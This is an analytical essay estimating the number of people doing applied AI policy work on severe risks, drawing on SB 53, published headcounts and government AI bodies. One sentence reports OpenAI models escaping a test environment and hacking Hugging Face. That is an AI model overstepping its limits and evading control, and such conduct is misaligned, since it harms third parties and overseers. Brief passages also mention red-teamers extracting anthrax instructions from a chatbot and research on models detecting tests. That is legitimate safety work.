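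Spending does not guarantee influence, however. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts two major studies. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues over four years and found no consistent link between lobbying resources and success. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page looked at the positions of the most powerful groups and industries across a much larger set of questions, and found that those positions did affect policy. Both may be right if reputation built over decades matters more than money spent on a particular fight.

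If AI policy is similar, a few organisations probably produce a large share of the field's results, and a total headcount of 500 is a poor guide to how much the field can achieve. But AI policy is much younger than the fields in these studies, and few of its groups have had time to build that sort of reputation.

### How many people worked on SB 53

No one has published a list of everyone who did substantial work on SB 53, so the count below is a rough estimate. It includes people who plausibly spent at least a few weeks on the law or on the report behind it. Only the 23 authors in the working group come from a published list. The other figures are guesses about how many people each organisation would have needed to do its known work.

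| Group | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Wiener, his staff and committee staff | 5 | 10 |
| Sponsors (Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action) | 6 | 15 |
| Governor's office | 2 | 5 |
| Expert working group | 5 | 23 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 3 |
| Other companies and trade associations | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 23 | 68 |

Between about 25 and 70 people did substantial work, most of them part-time. If they averaged a fifth of a year each, that comes to between 5 and 14 years of full-time work. Including the 24 people who reviewed the draft report, and one person from each of the other 50 supporting organisations, would raise the high estimate to about 140. The total would fall to perhaps 4 to 10 if it included only people who would clearly appear in a list of AI safety organisations, namely the staff of Encode and the Secure AI Project.

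### Why nobody can divide the credit

It is hard to work out how much of SB 53 each of these people was responsible for. One reason is that the records are missing. For *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff who had made the individual line edits in the final weeks, and a spokesperson said they were unable to answer. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, said the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He also said that Anthropic gave technical assistance and that Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade association.

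The cause of a policy change is often unclear, even when the sequence of events is known. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 deaths. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked at a hearing where that number came from, and it later became 50, perhaps because of her question. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking that companies following federal or international frameworks count as complying with state rules, and the final bill lets a state agency accept equivalent federal rules. That may have been because of the letter, or several people may have had the same idea.

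Better records still wouldn't solve the problem, because the participants depended on each other. Suppose the law would have failed without any one of Wiener, the governor or the sponsors. Each can then truthfully claim 100% of the credit, and their shares add up to 300%. If another group would have replaced Encode had it stayed away, Encode's share falls to almost nothing, although its staff did the same work. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, makes the shares add up to 100% by averaging what each party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. With three essential parties, each gets a third. But using the formula requires knowing what every combination of parties would have achieved without the rest, and nobody knows that for SB 53.

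Some contributions also have unintended or uncertain effects. Newsom set up the working group after vetoing SB 1047, so the people who lobbied for the veto helped to bring about the report that made SB 53 possible. The negotiators who gave up the audits may have saved the bill, or they may have given up its best part unnecessarily. Grossmann's *Artists of the Possible*, which draws on 268 histories of American policy, finds that policy generally depends on joint action by executive officials, legislators and interest group leaders, so SB 53 isn't unusual in this respect.

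Finally, dividing up the credit for a law assumes that the law did some good. The state's first summary of reported safety incidents isn't due until January 2027, and even that won't show which accidents the law prevented. (Poor policy work can also do harm, in which case the person responsible should get less than zero.)

### What a count of good workers can mean

A count of high-quality workers can mean the number of people who passed a stated test by a stated date. For example, the test could be whether officials in at least two offices had asked the person for advice more than once in the past year. Repeating the count a year later would show whether the group had grown. It would miss some excellent people and include some who were merely well connected, but readers would know what it measured.

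The number of people doing relevant, high-quality policy work can't mean the number who changed policy, because that would require dividing the credit. The count also depends largely on the test used. For SB 53, counting people who published includes the 23 people who wrote the working group's report but misses most of the sponsors' staff. Counting people whose proposals were adopted includes nearly everyone involved, even lobbyists who opposed the bill and got the amendments they wanted.

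Like policy work, technical alignment research includes weak papers and projects that have little to do with severe risks. If someone removes irrelevant and mediocre people from the policy count but not from the technical count, policy will look understaffed even if the two fields are the same size.

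## Headcounts of policy and technical staff

Most of the commonly quoted figures for the size of the two fields come from Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, who made an estimate in December 2022, and Stephen McAleese, who counted staff in September 2022 and September 2025. Both compared technical AI safety with non-technical AI safety, a category that combines policy with governance, strategy research, forecasting and advocacy. Neither tried to judge the quality of the work.

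The ratio of non-technical to technical staff, a rough measure of policy staff relative to technical staff, rose from about 0.3 in McAleese's 2022 count to about 0.8 in his 2025 count. Some of that increase is real, but much of it comes from how he counted.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

Hilton used different sources to make three estimates of the number of full-time equivalents working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He gave each estimate a 90% confidence interval.

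| Starting point | Technical FTEs | Governance and strategy FTEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 0.77 |
| Gavin Leech's estimate | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 0.17 |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 0.30 |

AI Watch is a public database of people and organisations in the field. Hilton used its counts of staff and researchers at each organisation to estimate how many FTEs worked directly on the risk. He warned that the database might omit some organisations, count some people twice, or include people who had left. One reader of McAleese's 2022 post had recently searched the database and couldn't find GovAI, which was among the largest policy groups at the time.

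Leech's earlier estimate included a share of academic computer science. Hilton adjusted that share to fit his own definition and added a similar estimate for academics in other subjects. The academics are presumably why this technical figure is more than twice as high as the other two. Hilton made only minor changes to McAleese's sorting of organisations for the estimate based on that count.

He then combined the three estimates using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which gives a single very high estimate less influence than an ordinary average would.

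- Technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312
- Governance and strategy: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The total is 419 people, 74% of them technical, which Hilton rounded to about 400 and three quarters. (Ordinary averages would have given 348 and 111.) His 90% interval for the total was 200 to 1,000.

The figure of "three quarters technical" is much less reliable than it sounds, because it averages estimates that disagree widely about the ratio. The AI Watch and McAleese estimates have almost identical totals, 347 and 348, but policy makes up 44% of one and 23% of the other. If Leech's academics are included, there are nearly six technical people for every policy person.

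Hilton's figure replaced the 300 people that 80,000 Hours had counted that August. Both figures imply about 100 people in policy, while the number in technical work rose from about 200 to 300. Hilton said the change reflected a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers.

He also estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff. He based this on the ratio of researchers to all staff at organisations where AI Watch had enough data, but his 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is extremely uncertain. Direct and complementary work are also harder to separate in applied policy than in research. For example, arranging meetings is support work at a laboratory but may be direct work in policy if the meetings are with legislators.

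### McAleese's two counts

McAleese's 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, estimated that there were 277 technical researchers (95% interval 99–558) and 86 non-technical ones (41–203), which he rounded to 300 and 100. He listed organisations and estimated how many researchers each had, using staff pages, LinkedIn, author counts from safety publications, and information from some people who worked there. He said he had put more work into the technical figure, and that technical research has clearer boundaries.

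McAleese's figure of 86 came partly from an argument in the comments. A reader, Mauricio, thought the right number was about 55, because CSET doesn't focus on AI safety and several university centres had only a few people who did. McAleese cut some of his estimates and deleted two organisations, but he also doubled his figures for OpenAI and DeepMind from five to ten each, and added Open Philanthropy and a row for researchers elsewhere. With Mauricio's 55, the ratio in 2022 would have been 0.20 instead of 0.31.

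McAleese used a similar method for *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He found organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites himself. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he called "an intuitive guess" of its headcount. The numbers look like guesses, since 29 of the 45 non-technical entries are multiples of five.

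The first version of McAleese's post gave 620 active technical and 489 non-technical FTEs. He later corrected these to 604 and 500, and both versions round to the familiar 600 and 500. The corrected text mentions 49 non-technical organisations, but the table still lists the original 45, so any breakdown of the non-technical total has to start from 489.

### How much of the 489 is applied work

McAleese gave every organisation one label. Adding up his entries by label gives these totals:

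| Label | Organisations | FTEs | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 223 | European AI Office (50) |
| Research | 17 | 161 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25) |
| Advocacy | 9 | 79 | Pause AI (20) |
| Forecasting | 1 | 20 | Epoch AI (20) |
| Whistleblower support and watchdog | 2 | 6 | AI Whistleblower Initiative (5) |
| Total | 45 | 489 | |

The labels are only a rough guide to who does applied work. "Governance" covers both the European AI Office, which enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, and GovAI, where most people are researchers. CSET and Open Philanthropy are both labeled "research", although CSET's analysts brief Congress and Open Philanthropy's staff mostly decide on grants. The AI Futures Project is labeled "advocacy", although it is best known for its forecasts.

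A cautious count of applied workers would include only the advocacy organisations and the three government bodies: the European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute (25 in this table) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10). That comes to 164 FTEs, or about a third of the total. Counting everyone in the governance, advocacy, whistleblower support and watchdog categories gives 308 FTEs, or 63%.

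The true share is probably between these. If half of the other 138 people under governance do applied work, along with a fifth of those under research and all six in the whistleblower and watchdog groups, the total is about 270, a little over half of the 489. The half and the fifth are guesses, and lowering them to a third and a tenth would reduce the total to about 230.

Advocacy organisations have 16% of all the FTEs, or 20% without the three government bodies. The latter figure is close to the 22% in Green-Lowe's US count, which also left out government staff. However, Green-Lowe sorted individual people, while McAleese's 79 includes any researchers and office managers at the advocacy groups.

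The technical list needs the same narrowing. In the corrected table, 100 of the 604 technical FTEs are at organisations that McAleese labels as evaluations, 122 are under interpretability, 21 under AI security and 5 under forecasting. Removing these leaves 356 who might be doing alignment in the narrower sense. There are then about 0.76 applied policy workers for each alignment researcher, compared with 0.45 if only the policy side is narrowed. (The 356 is probably a bit low, because all 40 people listed at Anthropic are under interpretability, and the company does plenty of other alignment research.)

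Some evaluators do applied policy work, and how they are classified could change which field is larger. McAleese's corrected totals are 500 people in policy and 604 in technical work. Moving all 100 evaluators from technical work to policy would change the totals to 600 in policy and 504 in technical work.

### Growth between 2022 and 2025

McAleese's non-technical total rose by 403 FTEs between his two posts, from 86 to 489. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 195 of the 403, and this part of the growth is real if his guesses are about right. The 12 organisations on both lists grew by 90 FTEs, from 76 to 166.

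But another 107 FTEs are at ten organisations, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, that already existed by the end of 2021 and weren't on the 2022 list. Adding them in 2025 makes the field look as if it grew when only the list did. (Three organisations founded in 2022 add 21, and McAleese dropped his row of ten researchers elsewhere.)

Some of the growth at the 12 familiar organisations is also doubtful. In 2022 Mauricio persuaded McAleese to cut his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at Cambridge, from ten people to four. The figure in the 2025 list is 25. That increase accounts for 21 of the 90, and it probably has more to do with whom McAleese counted than with hiring.

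The 2022 technical list is also missing 13 entries from the 2025 list that date from 2021 or earlier and now have 96 FTEs, although it counted some of those people as independent researchers. If the organisations missing from each list had half their current staff in 2022, and CFI is counted as generously as in 2025, the 2022 figures become about 160 non-technical and 325 technical. The ratio would then have been about 0.5, and would have risen much less than in the published totals. Policy staff would still have grown faster, roughly tripling while technical staff nearly doubled.

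McAleese's own growth rates, 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones, are harder to use. He assumed that each organisation had its present number of staff from the year it was founded, so his model counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010, the year it started. For 2015, the model gives about 50 technical safety researchers worldwide. A reader who was around then thought there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. Overstating the early headcounts makes growth look slower than it was.

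His 2022 post gave a technical growth rate of 28%, but it assumed that organisations grew steadily from nothing, so the drop from 28% to 21% is not evidence of a slowdown. For non-technical work, he fitted a straight line to the figures. A straight line adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage growth falls over time, and the 30% can only be some kind of average.

### Errors in the 2025 count

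Readers found several mistakes in the 2025 lists, and others are visible in the tables. The table below shows how each correction would change the ratio of 0.79, which is based on the first published totals, 489 and 620.

| Problem | Correction | New ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research listed twice, at 10 and 40 | Technical −20 | 0.82 |
| Anthropic missing from the policy list | Policy +10 | 0.80 |
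| CFI counted at 25 | Policy −19 | 0.76 |
| DeepMind's safety team counted at 30 | Technical +10 | 0.78 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI counted at 10 | Technical +8 | 0.78 |
| All five together | 480 policy, 618 technical | 0.78 |
| Academic safety research missed | Mostly technical, size unknown | Lower |
| Chinese groups missed | Mostly technical, size unknown | Lower |

The five errors with a known size almost cancel out. McAleese has already fixed the double entry for Apart Research, replacing it with a single row of 30. The correction for Anthropic is a guess that its policy team is as large as the ones he lists for OpenAI and DeepMind, and his figures for those are round numbers. A reader objected that it made little sense to include some leading companies and not others, and McAleese promised to add more.

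The correction for CFI comes from an employee, who thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on topics relevant to the most advanced AI, and that some of that quarter did technical evaluation work that also informs policy. He expected the same problem at other broad organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Applying his quarter to the institute's 15 people would lower the policy count by another 11. McAleese replied that he had tried to include only the relevant fraction of each organisation and might have overestimated some.

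A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a technical group at Berkeley, said that it had about 18 technical FTEs. He also made the most important criticism of the count, that it measures people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. He knew from his own area that a lot of technical safety research happens in university groups that don't use the label. McAleese agreed and gave the example of a researcher who splits the week between testing language models on ordinary benchmarks and working on new alignment methods, and who is not in McAleese's tables.

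In 2024, Vaipan asked whether anyone had updated the old figure of 400, and McAleese guessed in reply that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations had. Conference papers support his guess. Only about 150 of the 954 AI safety papers accepted at two large machine-learning conferences in 2026 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019. A language model identified the safety papers from their titles and abstracts, and the search for links will have missed some, but the trend is too large for these limitations to explain.

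The policy list also misses academics. McAleese found 45 Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. About eight of the 45 weren't at an organisation on his list. If the same share held in 2025, around 50 would be missing, and the real number is probably higher because the subject has spread to more universities. Even so, adding academics most likely lowers the ratio, because academic computer science is very large. When Hilton included a small share of it, the ratio fell to 0.17.

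The technical list also seems to undercount Chinese groups more than the policy list does. The reader who raised these groups said that many were missing from the technical list, including some that openly describe their work as AI safety. That list has one Chinese group, at Peking University, with ten people, while the policy list has at least 23 FTEs at Chinese organisations.

The 2025 list also undercounts independent researchers. It includes only a couple, while McAleese's 2022 technical count included 80 people who worked alone, in training programmes or as graduate students. Adding 80 people to the 2025 list would lower the ratio to 0.70.

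A few entries lower the ratio instead. The technical list includes 20 people at the training programme MATS, 18 at Constellation and 10 at the London Initiative for AI Safety. These organisations mainly provide training, office space and support to researchers, so many of their staff aren't researchers. Removing these 48 people from the technical list and the 15 grantmakers from the policy list would raise the ratio to 0.83.

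One reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's revisions. McAleese estimated that there were under 50 technical researchers in 2016 in his 2022 post, but over 100 in his 2025 post. The reader argued that if McAleese tends to notice people years after they start, his current total is probably 50–100% too low, which would mean about 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. However, some of the revision comes from the assumption that organisations never grow, so the undercount is likely smaller than the reader's method implies.

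### Figures from 2026

Nobody seems to have published an organisation-by-organisation count for 2026. The closest is a short passage in 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), which cites the total of 1,100 and suggests that it may be too low because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. The list isn't quite that narrow, since it includes CFI and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The article's own estimate is "a few thousand" people.

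80,000 Hours doesn't explain how it arrived at "a few thousand" people or divide them into policy and technical staff. Its number also covers a wider set of problems than Hilton's estimate did, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, then about 1,900 of them are missing from McAleese's lists. The ratio of policy to technical staff would be 0.2 if the missing people were all technical and about 4 if they all worked on policy. Neither extreme is plausible, but enough people are missing that which field is larger depends on how they are divided.

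McAleese's two lists would be easier to update because a few organisations make up much of the total. The AI Security Institute has 75 FTEs across the two lists and the European AI Office has 50. Anthropic, GovAI and DeepMind have 40 each, METR has 31, Apart Research has 30, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, has 29. Accurate staff numbers for these eight would replace the guesses behind about 31% of all the FTEs. The two largest are government bodies, but the lists leave out officials elsewhere in government.

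## People the headcounts leave out, and a worked estimate

Field counts start from lists of organisations, so they are least accurate for people who work on AI policy inside a ministry, a legislature, a company or a law faculty. Some of these people are fairly easy to find, because officials and journalists have given rough staff numbers for the three government bodies on McAleese's 2025 lists. All three now look larger than he assumed. Estimating other groups, such as congressional staff who spend part of their week on AI, takes a lot of guesswork.

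### Three government AI bodies

The best figures are for the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who put the office's staff at 145, in six teams. The AI safety team has 38 people, the regulation and compliance team has 34, and the other four have 73 in total.

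Press reports from the same summer give smaller numbers, which mostly seem to describe the AI safety team alone. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counts 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, gives 37. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the New York Times gave about 40 in September. These differences matter much less than whether to include the 34 people in regulation and compliance, who nearly double the count, from 38 to 72. McAleese's figure of 50 falls between the two.

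The office may soon be larger. Soares explains that the Commission has proposed 38 posts for monitoring AI companies but needs the 2027 budget to pay for them. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) less carefully describes the EU as already adding the 38 people. EU ministers adopted the 2027 budget in November 2026, and the European Parliament was expected to vote on it on 25 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ministers adopt €211.5 billion budget as parliamentary approval looms* (2026). The totals ministers announced don't show whether the budget includes the 38 posts.

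Funded posts can also go unfilled. The safety team had trouble hiring and went without a permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal. The Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, in Dagens PS, largely blames the EU's rigid pay scales, which can't compete with private-sector AI salaries.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff. It also has policy, operations and strategy teams, but doesn't give their size. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the whole institute at roughly 100. Both figures can be right only if the other teams are tiny, which seems unlikely for a body that advises ministers and works with several governments. The newspaper may have used the technical figure as the total. A reasonable guess for the total is about 130 people, compared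 with 75 across McAleese's two lists.

Dividing those 130 into technical and policy staff is harder. The New York Times watched four of the institute's experts trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. The experts report such failures to the companies, which then try to fix them, so their work is both technical and applied policy work. Other staff study whether models can detect that they are being tested, which is closer to research. Jade Leung, who asked in 2017 where policy research belonged in Flynn's scheme, is now both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, so she could reasonably be counted in either group.

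The institute also has trouble keeping and using experts. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn at most £145,000, and many turned down much higher pay at AI companies. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff and that slow security clearance can keep experts who recently moved to Britain out of classified discussions. The government is disbanding the institute's parent department, and Computer Weekly reported a warning in the House of Lords that such a reorganisation takes 12 months.

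The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is the smallest. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times CAISI's staff, so if the British have 130 people, the Americans have fewer than 43. CAISI's budget of about $15 million for the year also suggests a small staff, since 50 people would leave $300,000 each for salaries, computing and everything else.

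CAISI's staff may be shrinking. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes departures and the lack of a permanent director, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials will leave for the White House. A payroll count would also miss some people who work at CAISI. *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page from its parent institute, NIST, offers guest researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs.

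Congress may pay for more staff. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million.

These are the total staff numbers that the estimate below uses:

| Body | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
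| EU AI Office | 145 | 145 | 145 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 100 | 130 | 160 |
| CAISSI | 25 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 270 | 310 | 355 |

### Officials and fellows elsewhere in government

The officials who make the most important decisions about AI may not work for an AI body. In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had withheld from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. Transformer repeats a Politico list of seven officials who took part in the early discussions about Mythos. They included the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the White House staff secretary, and none has "AI" in their job title. CAISI seems to have tested the model just before it went offline, but its results apparently had little influence.

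If each of those seven spent two weeks on Mythos, their time adds up to about a quarter of an FTE, but that figure is a very poor measure of their importance. An estimate in FTEs can therefore show how much labour goes into the work, but it is little guide to who holds power.

The contribution of congressional staff is easier to bound. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 current members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). If each has one aide who spends a fifth of the week on the subject, that is 8 FTEs. If all 535 members had such an aide, it would be 107. The true number is probably closer to 8, because most members have not discussed these issues publicly, though committee staff would add some.

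Lists of organisations easily miss people on fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress place people with technical knowledge in congressional offices, and Horizon also places them in federal agencies. A headcount of Horizon includes the staff who run the programme but not the fellows. Fellows who stay on as permanent aides then look like any other government employees. The estimate assumes that 40 fellows work on AI at any one time, which is a guess. Many of them will spend their time on chips, privacy or military technology.

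The New York Times names seven other countries with institutes like the British one: Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. If each employs 15 people, the total is 105, but the 15 is also a guess. International organisations probably add fewer. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that fewer than five core AI safety organisations spend any time engaging with the United Nations, but that figure covers groups trying to influence the UN, not UN staff.

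### Staff needed to carry out new rules

A new law creates work for officials whether or not anybody hires them to do it. The AI Act shows what the work involves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and it began in late August with formal requests for information. (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August.)

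The AI Office sent one set of requests to developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data. Staff have to read all the replies. If the replies aren't good enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, which takes people who know how to test one. The Commission can then order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

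The second set of requests is mainly about copyright and transparency. Officials who spend the autumn reading summaries of training data are doing applied AI policy work, but little of it concerns severe risk. The same will usually be true of staff at the national authorities that enforce the Act's rules for most other AI systems. Including all these people would greatly increase a count of applied workers but hardly change a count of those working on severe risks.

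Even staff with the right expertise may lack the power to deal with a problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) relays the New York Times' finding that it was unclear whether the EU AI Act covered the incident, because the Act generally exempts tests that take place before release. Uuk also reports that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

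Some outside groups want far more staff for this work than the Commission has asked for. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, describes an open letter in which eight think tanks asked for 160 staff by 2030. If all 38 of the Commission's new posts went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, less than half the number in the letter. The think tanks work on AI safety and would naturally like a stronger regulator, so 160 is an opening request rather than an independent measure of the workload.

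American states are also making rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028. Audits mostly create jobs outside government, at audit firms and the companies they audit. California needs officials to run its registry of auditors, but they don't have to do the audits themselves. The estimate includes about 15 state officials across all these laws, a guess that could be badly out of date by 2028.

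Adding 40 fellows, 50 legislative staff and 105 people at other national institutes brings the total to 210. Another 40 for national authorities, the White House and everyone else brings the middle estimate for other officials to 250. The low estimate is 100 and the high estimate is 600.

### Company staff and lobbyists

AI companies employ people to write rules for testing and releasing models, to make sure the company obeys the law, and to lobby. Six companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, are missing from McAleese's policy list. If each has ten policy staff, the number he gives for OpenAI and for DeepMind, they would add 60 people. Sixty is probably too low for all their policy staff, because large companies have many lawyers and lobbyists, but it may be about right for those who work mainly on safety rules.

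Public lobbying registers in Washington and Brussels show which organisations and people lobby, but not how much of their time goes to AI, so they are a poor guide to the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) lobbying on AI. A lobbyist for a software company might list AI alongside tax, immigration and data protection. If 1,000 registered lobbyists each spent 5% of their time on AI, that would be 50 FTEs.

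The Commission's meeting records give a better sense of how much access industry has. In 2023, industry had seven times as many senior meetings on AI as civil society. Google alone had ten, almost as many as all of civil society, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. But the figures cover only 2023, when the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and a meeting on AI could have been about subsidies or data centres.

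As a rough illustration, suppose industry also had seven advocates for each one on the other side. The advocacy organisations in McAleese's count have 79 FTEs, so industry would have about 550. Including these industry advocates would more than double the middle estimate below.

A headcount could reasonably include people who lobby against regulation. Some sincerely think a particular bill would make things worse, and if they are right, defeating it is good policy work. Counting only supporters of regulation also assumes that regulation is beneficial, which policymakers still dispute.

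Someone considering a career in AI policy wants to know how many people already do the work they would do. An extra lobbyist trying to remove an audit requirement from a bill doesn't reduce the need for people advocating audits, and may even increase it. So it is best to count opponents separately from the people trying to reduce the risks, as a measure of how much resistance the work faces.

Sorting people by employer would be a mistake, though, because the same company's lobbyists can support oversight at one time and resist it at another. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI, which tests its models, more money and support, according to AP. Its earlier letter to Newsom sought another way to comply with California's rules. The estimate leaves out people whose main job is lobbying for industry, but includes company staff who write safety rules or carry them out.

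### Academics in law and social science

Judging by the number of academics who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, McAleese's list missed about 50 people. That is the best available indicator of how many academics study the subject, but many legal scholars and political scientists who study AI would use another label, such as "technology law", so 50 is more likely a minimum than a best guess.

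Most of them probably don't do much applied work on severe risks. For example, Desara Dushi, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, explained to Soares that the AI Act's exception for "obvious" interactions with AI relies on consumer law's idea of the average consumer and remains vague. This kind of analysis could help an official enforce the rules, but it concerns whether people know they are talking to a chatbot, not severe risks.

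Academics can also do important applied work in a small share of their time. The heads of California's working group included a university dean, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chairs the scientific panel set up under the AI Act. Both roles are probably part-time. The estimate adds 100 academics in the middle case and assumes they spend a fifth of their time on applied work.

### The estimate

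The estimate multiplies each group's staff by the share of their time spent on applied work, then by the share of that applied work that concerns severe risks. It adds the groups together and multiplies that total by the share of the work that is strong. All figures are FTEs for late 2026.

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field organisations outside government | 400 × 20% × 70% = 56 | 550 × 45% × 80% = 198 | 800 × 55% × 90% = 396 |
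| Three main government bodies | 270 × 25% × 70% = 47 | 310 × 50% × 75% = 116 | 355 × 80% × 90% = 256 |
| Other officials and fellows | 100 × 50% × 20% = 10 | 250 × 60% × 40% = 60 | 600 × 80% × 50% = 240 |
| Company staff not already counted | 20 × 50% × 30% = 3 | 60 × 70% × 50% = 21 | 150 × 90% × 70% = 95 |
| Academics not already counted | 50 × 10% × 20% = 1 | 100 × 20% × 40% = 8 | 300 × 40% × 60% = 72 |
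| Applied work on severe risks | 117 | 403 | 1,058 |
| Share judged strong | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Strong applied work on severe risks | 12 | 121 | 635 |

The first row starts from the 489 non-technical staff in McAleese's headcount and subtracts the 85 at the three government bodies, which have their own row, leaving 404. The low case assumes no growth since September 2025, and the middle case adds a little over a year of growth at about 30% a year. The high case, 800, is a guess that allows for organisations missing from his list.

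The applied shares in that row are again based on McAleese's labels, but now exclude the three government bodies. They range from 20%, counting only the advocacy organisations, to 55%, counting everyone outside research and forecasting. The middle case keeps the earlier guesses about governance and research staff. The shares for severe risks are also guesses. Most of these organisations exist because of severe risks, but many people at broad ones such as CFI work on other things.

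For the three government bodies, the low case includes only the safety team at the EU's AI Office and the policy staff McAleese listed at the British and American bodies. The middle case includes 72 people at the AI Office and half the staff at the other two bodies, while the high case includes the same 72 and everyone at the other two. For severe risks, the middle case includes the AI Office's safety team and assumes that nine-tenths of the applied work at the British and American bodies qualifies.

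Nearly all the figures in the next three rows are guesses. The share on severe risks is low for other officials because most of those who deal with AI also handle privacy, procurement, consumer protection or industrial policy. It is somewhat higher for company staff because that row covers people who write and apply safety rules, though many of those rules concern ordinary misuse.

The share judged strong is the weakest input. The 10% in the low case is based on Grossmann's finding that few successful interest groups had three or more successes. That finding is about organisations in many fields, so it only loosely supports a figure for people in this one. The 60% in the high case would fit a much easier test, such as whether an experienced colleague would call the work competent and useful. The 30% is a guess between them.

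### Which input changes the result most

The next table changes one part of the estimate at a time and keeps everything else at its middle value. The starting point is 121 FTEs of strong work.

| What changes | Result at low value | Result at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Share judged strong | 40 | 242 |
| Field organisations | 78 | 180 |
| Other officials and fellows | 106 | 175 |
| Three main government bodies | 100 | 163 |
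| Company staff | 116 | 143 |
| Academics | 119 | 140 |

The share of workers judged strong affects the estimate by far the most, even though each of the other rows changes three inputs at once. Better lists of organisations would therefore not much improve the estimate of high-quality workers. Two people could agree on every name and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of six, because one counts only people with a record of changing policy and the other counts anyone competent.

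The figure of about 400 FTEs for all applied work on severe risks is more useful, since it doesn't depend on that judgment. Its low and high cases, 117 and 1,058, are more extreme than the evidence suggests, because each requires every input to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors in the five groups are independent, squaring each group's distance from its middle value, adding the squares and taking the square root gives a range of about 240 to 720. The errors aren't fully independent, since someone with a broad idea of applied work would use higher shares in every row, so the true range should be somewhat wider.

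Just under half of the 400 work at think tanks, advocacy groups and other organisations in the field outside government. About 175 are officials or fellows, and the rest work in companies and universities. McAleese's lists already include some of the officials, but a count limited to organisations that campaign or do research on AI safety would miss more than half of the people doing applied work.

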